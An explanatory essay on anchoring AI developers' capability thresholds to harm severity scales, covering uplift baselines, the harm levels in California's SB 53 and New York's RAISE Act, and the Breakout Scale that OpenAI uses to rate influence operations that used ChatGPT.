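# Anchoring AI capability thresholds to severity scales for real-world harm

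## What capability thresholds and severity scales measure

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A severity scale ranks events by the harm they did, such as the number of people an epidemic killed, the damage from a cyberattack or the reach of a propaganda campaign. AI companies have written thresholds since 2023, largely for harms that nobody had yet seen a model cause, whereas health agencies, cyber agencies and propaganda analysts built their scales around past events. Companies now use their thresholds to help decide what to release and to whom, so it matters whether anyone can link a given level of ability to a definite amount of harm.

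### How a scaling policy works

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It rested on what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone build a weapon. Safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access stop people from misusing a model's abilities, or the model from misdirecting them. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. By May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that followed Anthropic's lead, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks.

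OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the procedure most clearly. Staff first write a threat model, which describes how someone could use the model to cause severe harm. They use it to set two thresholds in each area of concern, High and Critical. Every covered model then goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. When the company wants firmer evidence, it adds slower work, such as laboratory studies or sessions in which experts try to extract dangerous help. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it, but OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and judges whether the model has reached a threshold. A model at High needs adequate safeguards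 before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. The advisory group also judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and company leadership makes the final decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers, separates the judgement about capability from the judgement about safeguards in its survey of members' practice. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the threshold for the first an "enabling capability threshold" and the threshold for the second an "acceptable deployment threshold". "Capability threshold" on its own normally means the first.

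OpenAI went through these steps with a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received the Critical designation. The safeguards included restricted access. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that a broad release would follow soon but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

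The "then" half of the commitment is less fixed than the Astra case might suggest. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework that August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had gone further in February with the third version of its framework, which separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. That version no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it cannot keep risk acceptable. Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that companies have an incentive not to declare that they have crossed a threshold when crossing it triggers expensive measures.

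### Risk, compute and ability

Risk, in the definition that Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, gave to the experts they polled, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = probability × severity

A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 5,000 people has an expected toll of five deaths a year, the same as a road junction where five people die every year. Few people would regulate the two in the same way, so risk limits usually specify a size of harm as well as a probability.

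A limit of that sort is called a risk threshold. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight, customarily at about one in a billion for large airliners. They can do so because they have decades of flight data and know how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this as the main reason risk thresholds are rare in AI.

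A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Anyone with the training records can check this number. But compute is a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms let small models do what once required large ones, and many large models do nothing dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

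Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in company frameworks. A typical example is OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model meets if it can give meaningful help to a "novice" (someone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Evaluators can test for that, at least roughly. But the threshold only describes what a novice could do with the model, without giving a death toll or a probability. The harm that OpenAI fears is described elsewhere in the document.

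### Uplift and its baseline

"Meaningful help" implies a comparison. Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than without it, and the baseline is what they can achieve without it. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 can complete it with a new model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a tripling. If novices already have last year's model, with which 14 in 100 succeed, the uplift from the same new model is one percentage point.

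So the choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses the threshold, and the three developers use different baselines. The table compares biological thresholds from OpenAI's framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, and Anthropic also has a lower threshold for weapons that are not novel.

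| Threshold | Who gets the help | What it lets them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

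All three baselines are set in the past or exclude generative AI. The alternative is to compare each model with what is already on the market. That comparison stays current, but the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which a series of models could together add a great deal of risk even though each adds too little to cross a threshold. OpenAI and Google both use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, then take rivals' models into account when deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

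Measuring uplift is hard. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the study ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and admits that, because it was uncertain itself, it could make only a weak case for others to act.

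### What happened and what could happen

Seismologists describe an earthquake by its magnitude and its intensity. Magnitude reflects the energy that the fault releases, and each whole step up the scale means about 32 times as much energy. Intensity, on the Mercalli scale from I to XII, describes the shaking and damage at a given place, so an earthquake with a single magnitude has many intensities, high on soft ground near the fault and low a few hundred kilometres away. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti and killed, by most estimates, more than 100,000 people. The following month a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released roughly 500 times as much energy and killed around 500 people. The Haitian fault lay close to a crowded capital full of weak buildings, while the Chilean fault lay offshore, in a country with strict building codes.

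An outcome scale, such as Mercalli intensity, grades harm or spread that has already happened. A hazard rating scores how much harm something could do, either before any harm occurs or independently of it. Earthquake magnitude is loosely comparable to a hazard rating, but seismologists calculate it after an earthquake, whereas an evaluator tries to rate a model before its release.

A capability threshold measures hazard, meaning what a model could do in the wrong hands. The harm that follows also depends on who wants to cause it, which safeguards hold, and how well the victims have prepared. An attack assisted by a very capable model might fail because a technician notices it in time, and it would then score close to zero on an outcome scale. A crude attack that any model from years ago could have assisted might shut down a hospital with no backups and score high. Someone who inferred the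 two models' capabilities from these outcomes would rank them in the wrong order.

Companies nevertheless mix capability and harm in a single sentence. Google's thresholds for biology and for cyberattacks both depend on additional expected harm "at severe scale", but don't give a figure for it. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the novel weapons it has in mind could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but on the first page of its framework rather than in the thresholds themselves. Meta starts with outcomes. As the Frontier Model Forum describes this approach, the developer first names the outcomes it considers intolerable, then writes scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable one. In each case the threshold is already tied to an outcome, but there is usually no scale on which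 an outsider could place that outcome.

### Connecting thresholds to observed harm

The simplest reason to supply that scale is that a threshold should have a stated purpose. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues polled 166 experts, who rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that thresholds should have a justification scored 1.42. Yet the same researchers observe that clear reasoning about why a model past a given threshold would be dangerous is often lacking. Critics now mostly argue over adjectives, but if a developer wrote that a threshold exists to prevent an event of a given size, they could dispute the size or whether the capability leads to such an event.

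Another reason to anchor thresholds to a severity scale is to make them easier to compare. Readers cannot tell from the table above whether Google's threshold is stricter than OpenAI's, because the actors, tasks and baselines differ. A common harm level would not remove those differences, but it would show whether the companies are at least trying to prevent the same harm.

Google and OpenAI both let past events inform their decisions about risk. Google lists the "historical incidence and severity of related events" among the considerations for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, alongside early test results on Astra, as grounds for strengthening safeguards faster. With a shared scale, people outside these companies could judge how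 much an event of a given size should count in such decisions. But OpenAI acknowledges that a new kind of risk may call for safeguards against harms that have never occurred. A developer can use a record of past harm to correct a threshold, but waiting for that record before setting one would defeat the threshold's purpose.

Connecting capability thresholds to severity scales takes five steps, each using the result of the one before.

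1. **Choose a harm level.** Someone has to say how large a harm the threshold is meant to prevent, for instance the loss of emergency care across a region for a week. This is a political choice more than a technical one, and a regulator is better placed to make it than a developer. In the survey, the proposal that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Governments alone scored −0.42, and panels that bring in academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08.
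2. **Find a scale for the domain.** The regulator, with specialists in the field, looks for an existing outcome scale on which that harm has a place. For the hospital example it would be one that cyber agencies use to grade attacks.
3. **Derive the capability threshold.** The developer works backwards from the harm to the abilities an attacker would need and lacks today. Google describes its own method in much these terms: it traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and takes the minimal set of capabilities that a model must have to follow them. An independent evaluator should check the reasoning and run or repeat the tests.
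4. **Grade incidents.** When an AI system contributes to harm, or someone uses one in an attempt to cause it, the event gets a grade on the same scale. Near misses, which did little damage but could plausibly have done much more, need a hazard rating too, or they would vanish from the record. The developer holds the logs and has to share them, but a regulator or an accredited third party should assign the grade. The experts gave a score of 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and the same temptation applies to a company grading its own accident.
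5. **Revise the threshold.** The developer compares what happened with what the threshold assumed, and moves the line or rewrites it if the two disagree. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate. An evaluator can rerun the tests against the new wording. The regulator's part is to ask for the reasons, above all when a company has raised the line after an incident.

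## Choosing the harm level a threshold is meant to prevent

Several developers and two US states have specified how large a harm they want to prevent, and their answers differ enormously. California's legislature chose 50 casualties, while Anthropic explains one of its thresholds by comparison with COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people.

### Harm levels in state law

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The legislature set the level of harm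 and left each company to work out which capabilities could cause it.

To qualify, an incident must be large enough, and the model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human supervision. The supervision condition leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang used a model to destroy $5 billion worth of data and gang members directed the attack throughout, the incident would probably fall outside the definition, even though the damage would be five times the statutory level.

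New York's RAISE Act now has the same harm level as California's SB 53, after both states halved the number of casualties in earlier versions and kept the $1 billion in damages. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 put the level at more than 100 casualties or $1 billion, and by September 2025 the Assembly was using 50. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025 to prevent "critical harm", which Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) defines as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. The amended text from the New York State Senate says "more than fifty people", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note, confirms that the harm must arise from a single incident, as in California. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends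 the RAISE Act*.

California has no routine procedure for revisiting the figure. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. That makes some sense, because people's tolerance for mass death doesn't change every year as computing power does. But inflation will reduce the real value of the dollar figure. At 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 will buy what about $740 million bought in 2025, so the law will gradually cover smaller losses without anyone deciding that it should.

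### Harm levels in company frameworks

OpenAI uses two harm levels. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. That document's definition includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

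OpenAI's legal definition is narrower than the one in California's SB 53 in one respect, because it mentions deaths but not serious injuries. For example, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed 13 people, by the usual count, and severely injured about 50. The deaths and severe injuries combined would just pass California's threshold, but the deaths alone are about a quarter of OpenAI's figure. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so whether a borderline case like this one qualifies could depend on how a court interprets the term.

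The two OpenAI documents have almost identical capability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, although the minimum number of victims differs by a factor of about 40. That may be defensible, because a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 60 people or 6,000, depending on the pathogen and where the novice releases it, so one capability threshold could serve both harm levels. But readers then can't infer from OpenAI's harm level how strict its threshold is. The link is even weaker for its Critical threshold for biology, which OpenAI associates with millions of deaths, about a thousand times the minimum in its own definition.

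Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the current version of which took effect in July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in the policy and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. The policy comes closest to giving a number in its comparison with COVID-19, which applies only to novel chemical and biological weapons. For weapons that are not novel, it refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

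Google distinguishes two degrees of harm but doesn't quantify either. Its April 2026 framework introduced "tracked capability levels" for models that could lead to significant harm, below the existing "critical capability levels" for severe harm. Google also added a glossary to that version, but it has no entry for "significant" or "severe".

| Document | Harm level | Lowest number of people | Lowest sum |
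|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | 50 | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident | 50 | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | About 2,000 | About $200 billion |
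| Anthropic, novel weapons | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | About 7 million | Over $10 trillion |
| Google | "Significant" or "severe" | None given | None given |

The last two columns give the smallest amount that fits the wording, so "thousands" becomes 2,000. For COVID-19, they give the reported death toll and a conservative estimate of lost output, neither of which comes from Anthropic. Estimates of excess deaths are two or three times the reported toll.

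OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework may change the framework's row in the table. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the company's models are now approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

### Five orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the distance between two levels is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. For the lowest and highest numbers of people in the table:

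log₁₀(7,000,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 5.1

The highest level is therefore about 140,000 times the lowest in number of people and 10,000 times the lowest in money ($10 trillion compared with $1 billion). OpenAI's level for severe harm is about 40 times California's in number of people and about 200 times in money. If Anthropic's "existential threats" include the death of everyone alive, the highest level is more than 100 million times the lowest in deaths.

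A harm level that names both people and money implies an exchange rate between them. California's final wording treats 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million each. The earlier drafts, with 100 casualties, implied $10 million each. OpenAI's definition of severe harm implies around $100 million each, if "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are read as, for example, 1,000 people and $100 billion. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at a little over $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. OpenAI may not have intended this, but relative to casualties, its bar for financial harm is five times as high as California's. Cyberattacks do most of their measurable harm in money, so OpenAI's level is harder to reach with a cyberattack than with a pathogen.

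### What each level would have caught

The table below compares some well-known events with the three levels by size alone. None of the events involved a frontier model, so none would have met the legal definition of a catastrophic risk. The sums are common estimates and could easily be wrong by half.

| Event | Approximate size | Californian level | OpenAI's severe harm | COVID-19 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
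| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 13 deaths, about 50 severe injuries | Just reached | No | No |
| Theft from the Bybit cryptocurrency exchange, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Yes | No | No |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | $4 billion | Yes | No | No |
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | $10 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Halabja chemical attack, 1988 | At least 3,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | No |
| West African Ebola epidemic, 2013–2016 | More than 11,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | No |
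| COVID-19 | At least 7 million deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven events reach the lowest level, three reach OpenAI's and one reaches the highest. These are famous cases and not a sample, so the proportions mean little, but the kinds of event that fall short are more informative. Of the three that reach OpenAI's level, two were epidemics for which nobody has established a deliberate release, and the third, Halabja, was an attack by the Iraqi air force. NotPetya, often described as the costliest cyberattack in history, caused losses of about a twentieth of OpenAI's financial minimum. No past cyberattack, or chemical or biological attack by a small group, has reached OpenAI's level.

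WannaCry and NotPetya may not qualify even under the lowest level. SB 53 covers damage to, or loss of, "tangible or intangible property". Wiped computers and perhaps destroyed data would count, but much of the cost of both attacks came from halted factories and lost sales. The earlier Californian draft referred to "damage to rights in money or property", which might have covered more of those losses. A regulator who wants to count past events would first have to decide which losses to include.

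A big advantage of choosing a low harm level is that people can learn from the events that reach it. Suppose such events happen twice a year on average, and a new model doubles the rate. Over five years, analysts would expect 10 events without the model and 20 with it. Chance typically moves a count of 10 by about three in either direction (the square root of the expected number), so they would probably notice the change. But suppose events reach a high level only once a century. The chance of seeing none in five years is about 95% at the old rate and 90% at the doubled one, so analysts could learn almost nothing from five years without an event about whether the model had made the world more dangerous.

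The absence of past attacks is only weak evidence that the risk is low. No small group has killed thousands of people with a chemical or biological weapon since at least 1970. When an event has not happened in *n* years, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its annual rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/*n*. For 56 years, that limit is about 5%, so on this evidence alone the true rate could be close to zero or as high as one attack every 19 years. A developer who sets the harm level at thousands of deaths therefore has to rely on models of how an attack would unfold, with no past attacks of that size to check them against.

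The problem with the low level is that people can already do that much harm without AI. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely of fertiliser and fuel. OpenAI gives its closest scrutiny to a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or at the same cost. Attackers could already kill 50 people with those tools, so harm on that scale is net new only if AI brings it within reach of a different kind of attacker or lowers the cost. OpenAI also says that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A safety team that applies its strongest safeguards to every event that could kill 50 people will have less time for pandemics and will turn away many legitimate users.

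A regulator could use different harm levels for different purposes. It could count events from the Californian level upwards to learn from them, and demand a halt only for capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths. The smaller events would inform the higher threshold only to the extent that the same capabilities lead to both levels of harm.

### Leaving the level open

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue against a developer choosing any number. The paper covers only severe harms, which they describe as consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They think society, not Google DeepMind, should decide exactly where severe harm begins, guided by its collective tolerance for risk and its own idea of what counts as harm.

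This view of legitimacy is reasonable because people who never agreed to bear a risk have a better claim to set its limit than the company that profits from it. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues leaned toward this view, giving company-only thresholds their lowest score. Leaving the harm level open also avoids false precision and stops a developer from arguing that it can ignore a risk of 49 deaths because that falls just below a fixed limit.

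Until society decides which harms count as severe, a developer that defers to society on the question still has to answer it itself. Google's framework requires a safety case (a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable) before external deployment if the model reaches a threshold for severe harm, but not if it reaches only a threshold for significant harm. Google's staff must therefore decide which harms are severe, and outsiders cannot check the decision against a published standard. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

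Society has also given a partial answer since Shah and colleagues wrote, because two elected legislatures have debated the number and settled on the same one. Google could fairly reply that they chose it for laws about transparency and incident reporting, and that SB 53 doesn't require a company to stop work when a model could contribute to 51 deaths. Lawmakers have decided which risks they want companies to tell them about, but not which risks are intolerable.

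Outside reviewers have criticised the frameworks for this kind of vagueness. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated limit on how likely a given harm may be.

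Even OpenAI meets only half of that standard, because it gives a size for severe harm but no acceptable probability. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its account of how it accepts or rejects the remaining risk contains no figure for either. After the scoring, Google added its tier for significant harm to its framework and Anthropic rewrote its policy around written arguments for safety, but neither company published a number.

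Coggins and colleagues (2025) object that OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm too high. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, they argue that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of the risks from AI. The framework's wording is loose enough that they read "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" as more than 1,000 deaths or $100 billion, half the amounts in the table above. OpenAI says in the footnote that defines severe harm that its other safety work addresses many smaller harms. That is a fair reply about coverage, but a reader of the framework cannot tell how strong the safeguards are for an event that kills 500 people.

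Anthropic defends flexibility by arguing that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, but admits that two companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation that countries try to harmonise.

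Anthropic's point holds for tests and safeguards, which go out of date within months, but much less for harm levels. A company can say whether it is trying to prevent 50 deaths or 5 million without knowing what next year's models can do. A legislature should set the minimum, since it answers to the people at risk. It could let a regulator, advised by a panel from outside the industry, review the figure every few years and add higher levels for stricter measures. Developers could still adopt their own levels if they publish them and explain any difference from the legal one.

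### What the number has to specify

Whoever sets the level first has to decide whether to count deaths, financial damage or both. Deaths are easier to compare across countries, but most cyberattacks cause few, if any. Financial damage captures cyberattacks but undervalues harm to poor people, because the same destruction costs less where buildings are cheap and wages are low. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 200 times as many people as the one in Chile a month later, yet by most estimates the Chilean earthquake did more financial damage. The best of these options is to set a level for each and count an event that reaches either one, as long as the people who choose the numbers calculate how much money they are treating as equivalent to one death and are prepared to defend that figure. Some harms would still be missed. OpenAI lists influence operations and election interference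 among its systemic risks, and a successful one might kill nobody and damage no property.

The second decision is whether the harm must come from a single event. SB 53 requires this, which makes incidents easier to identify but excludes harm that accumulates across many events. If a model helped with 100 separate poisonings that killed 20 people each, 2,000 people would die and no single incident would reach the statutory level. Fraud losses already accumulate this way. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, spread over roughly 860,000 complaints.

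OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not say whether the harm must come from a single event. But one of OpenAI's tests for tracking a capability is that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy, which tends to exclude slow losses that somebody could still stop. Counting cumulative harm would include these losses, but it requires a time period, such as a year, and a rule for which events to group together. A single-event definition also needs a grouping rule. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, and a lawyer could describe it as one incident or as thousands. Grouping events by common cause, such as the same malware or the same attackers, would prevent a large attack from falling outside the definition because its victims were counted separately.

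The last decision is whether to measure all the harm in which a model played a part or only the increase over the baseline. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people from 1% to 1.5%, expected deaths rise from 20 to 30 a year, and the model accounts for 10 of the 30. Google measures the increase, as the word "additional" in its thresholds indicates. Anthropic commits to assessing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve any decision to rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own contribution small.

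SB 53 mixes the two approaches. It counts the whole harm of an incident to which a model materially contributed, but it excludes risks from information that people could find in a substantially similar form without a foundation model. Something like this mixture is hard to avoid. After an attack, investigators can count the dead, but they can only estimate how many would have died if the attacker had used a search engine instead. Absolute harm is therefore the better measure for grading incidents, but a capability threshold should depend on how much the model increases harm, because safeguards can prevent only the harm that the model makes possible.

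## Using influence-operation scales for manipulation thresholds

Harm levels defined by deaths and dollars would not capture a covert campaign that swayed an election. Investigators who track influence operations have their own outcome scale, the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020. Since 2024, OpenAI has used it to grade the influence operations it detects among ChatGPT users. The scale is therefore the obvious candidate for anchoring a threshold for manipulation, meaning the use of deception or psychological pressure to change what people believe or do.

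### How the Breakout Scale works

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) grades influence operations by how far they spread, which it treats as an approximation of potential impact. It does not measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, which is hard to establish. Investigators seldom know what the operators wanted to achieve, and they usually find an operation after it has started, too late to poll the audience beforehand. Even with polls, they could hardly separate the effect of fake accounts on a candidate's support from everything else that influenced voters at the time. Researchers can trace how content spreads, however, and content cannot change a community's beliefs unless it reaches that community.

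For an operation on social media, the analyst asks how many platforms it uses and whether its content has spread beyond the communities where the operators planted it. Nimmo calls this a breakout. The two answers together define the first three categories.

| | No spread to new communities | Spread to new communities |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | Category One | Category Two |
| Several platforms | Category Two | Category Three |

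An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media report or embed its content, even in a hostile article. It reaches Category Five when a celebrity, a politician or another prominent person with no connection to the operation repeats its message. Category Six requires a policy response, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

Nimmo's example of a Category One operation is a network of Polish Twitter accounts that posted 15,000 tweets within a few minutes in 2017, accusing political protesters of faking their popular support. Nobody else took up the accusation, and the traffic fell back to zero within a couple of hours. The Russian theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee in 2016 reached Category Six, the top of the scale, because the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, and several senior staff resigned after the emails were leaked.

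An operation can also reach Category Six with little effect. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, organised two opposing rallies in Houston over an Islamic centre and encouraged the protesters on one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen of those protesters came, along with about 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still counts it as a Six, because an analyst who had discovered the plan in advance would have had to treat it as urgent. The resignations in 2016 were an outcome, but the Houston rating is closer to a measure of hazard. Anyone who uses the scale as an anchor should record whether an operation reached Category Six because of its outcome or its hazard.

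The categories are ranks and, unlike earthquake magnitudes, are not separated by a fixed ratio. A Four is not twice as harmful as a Two, and an average of several ratings means little. An operation's category can also change over time. Nimmo describes the Internet Research Agency as having policy impact in late 2016 but only limited breakout on a single platform three years later, so a record of past operations has to state whether it rates each one at its peak.

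### What OpenAI's ratings show

None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) scored above Category Two. OpenAI gave the highest rating in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. By then the company had exposed 30 influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The table gives ratings for 16 of them.

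| Report | Operation | Apparent origin | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, including Doppelganger and Spamouflage | Russia, China, Iran, Israel | Two or lower |
| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia | Three, later lowered to Two |
| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | China | Four |
| June 2025 | Vague Focus | China | Low Two (public part only) |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Several countries | Low Four |
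| February 2026 | No Bell | Russia | Low Four |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Russia | High Three |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | One |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China | Two |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Low Three |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Five |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Four for articles, Two for comments |

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons of President Trump that attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Accounts that were probably fake then posted them on X. OpenAI found activity only on X, so the campaign could rate no higher than Category Two unless the press or a public figure had picked up the material. Most posts drew little or no engagement, and no genuine account with a large following spread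 the network's false claims that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. With one platform and no breakout, the campaign was a Category One.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also describes a second Chinese campaign, which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Neither campaign seems to have reached many people outside its own network, but the second one's operators posted on several platforms. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the first campaign Category 1 and the second Category 2, so the extra platforms raised the rating by a whole category.

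Nimmo counts hostile coverage as a breakout, because it can still introduce an operation to a new audience. Read literally, that rule would let OpenAI raise an obscure campaign's rating towards Category Four by exposing it and attracting press coverage. OpenAI appears to rate operations as they stood before it exposed them, which is sensible, but a regulator who adopted the scale would need to put that practice in writing.

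Nimmo, who designed the scale, is now the principal investigator at OpenAI, which uses it to grade misuse of its own product. The company's incentives are mixed, since a low rating suggests that the misuse did little harm and a high one makes the investigation look important. Outside research has led OpenAI to correct at least one rating. It first put Stop News in Category Three because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had added content to the sites through technical flaws. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two a year after it was first given.

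### Why a higher category does not mean a more capable model

The ratings in the table have risen since 2024 as models have become more capable, but Dark Clark, the only operation rated Five, is poor evidence that better models are producing more successful propaganda. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also generated fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. But much of what their front organisation published seems to have been original research by employees in Latin America who did not know they were working for Russians.

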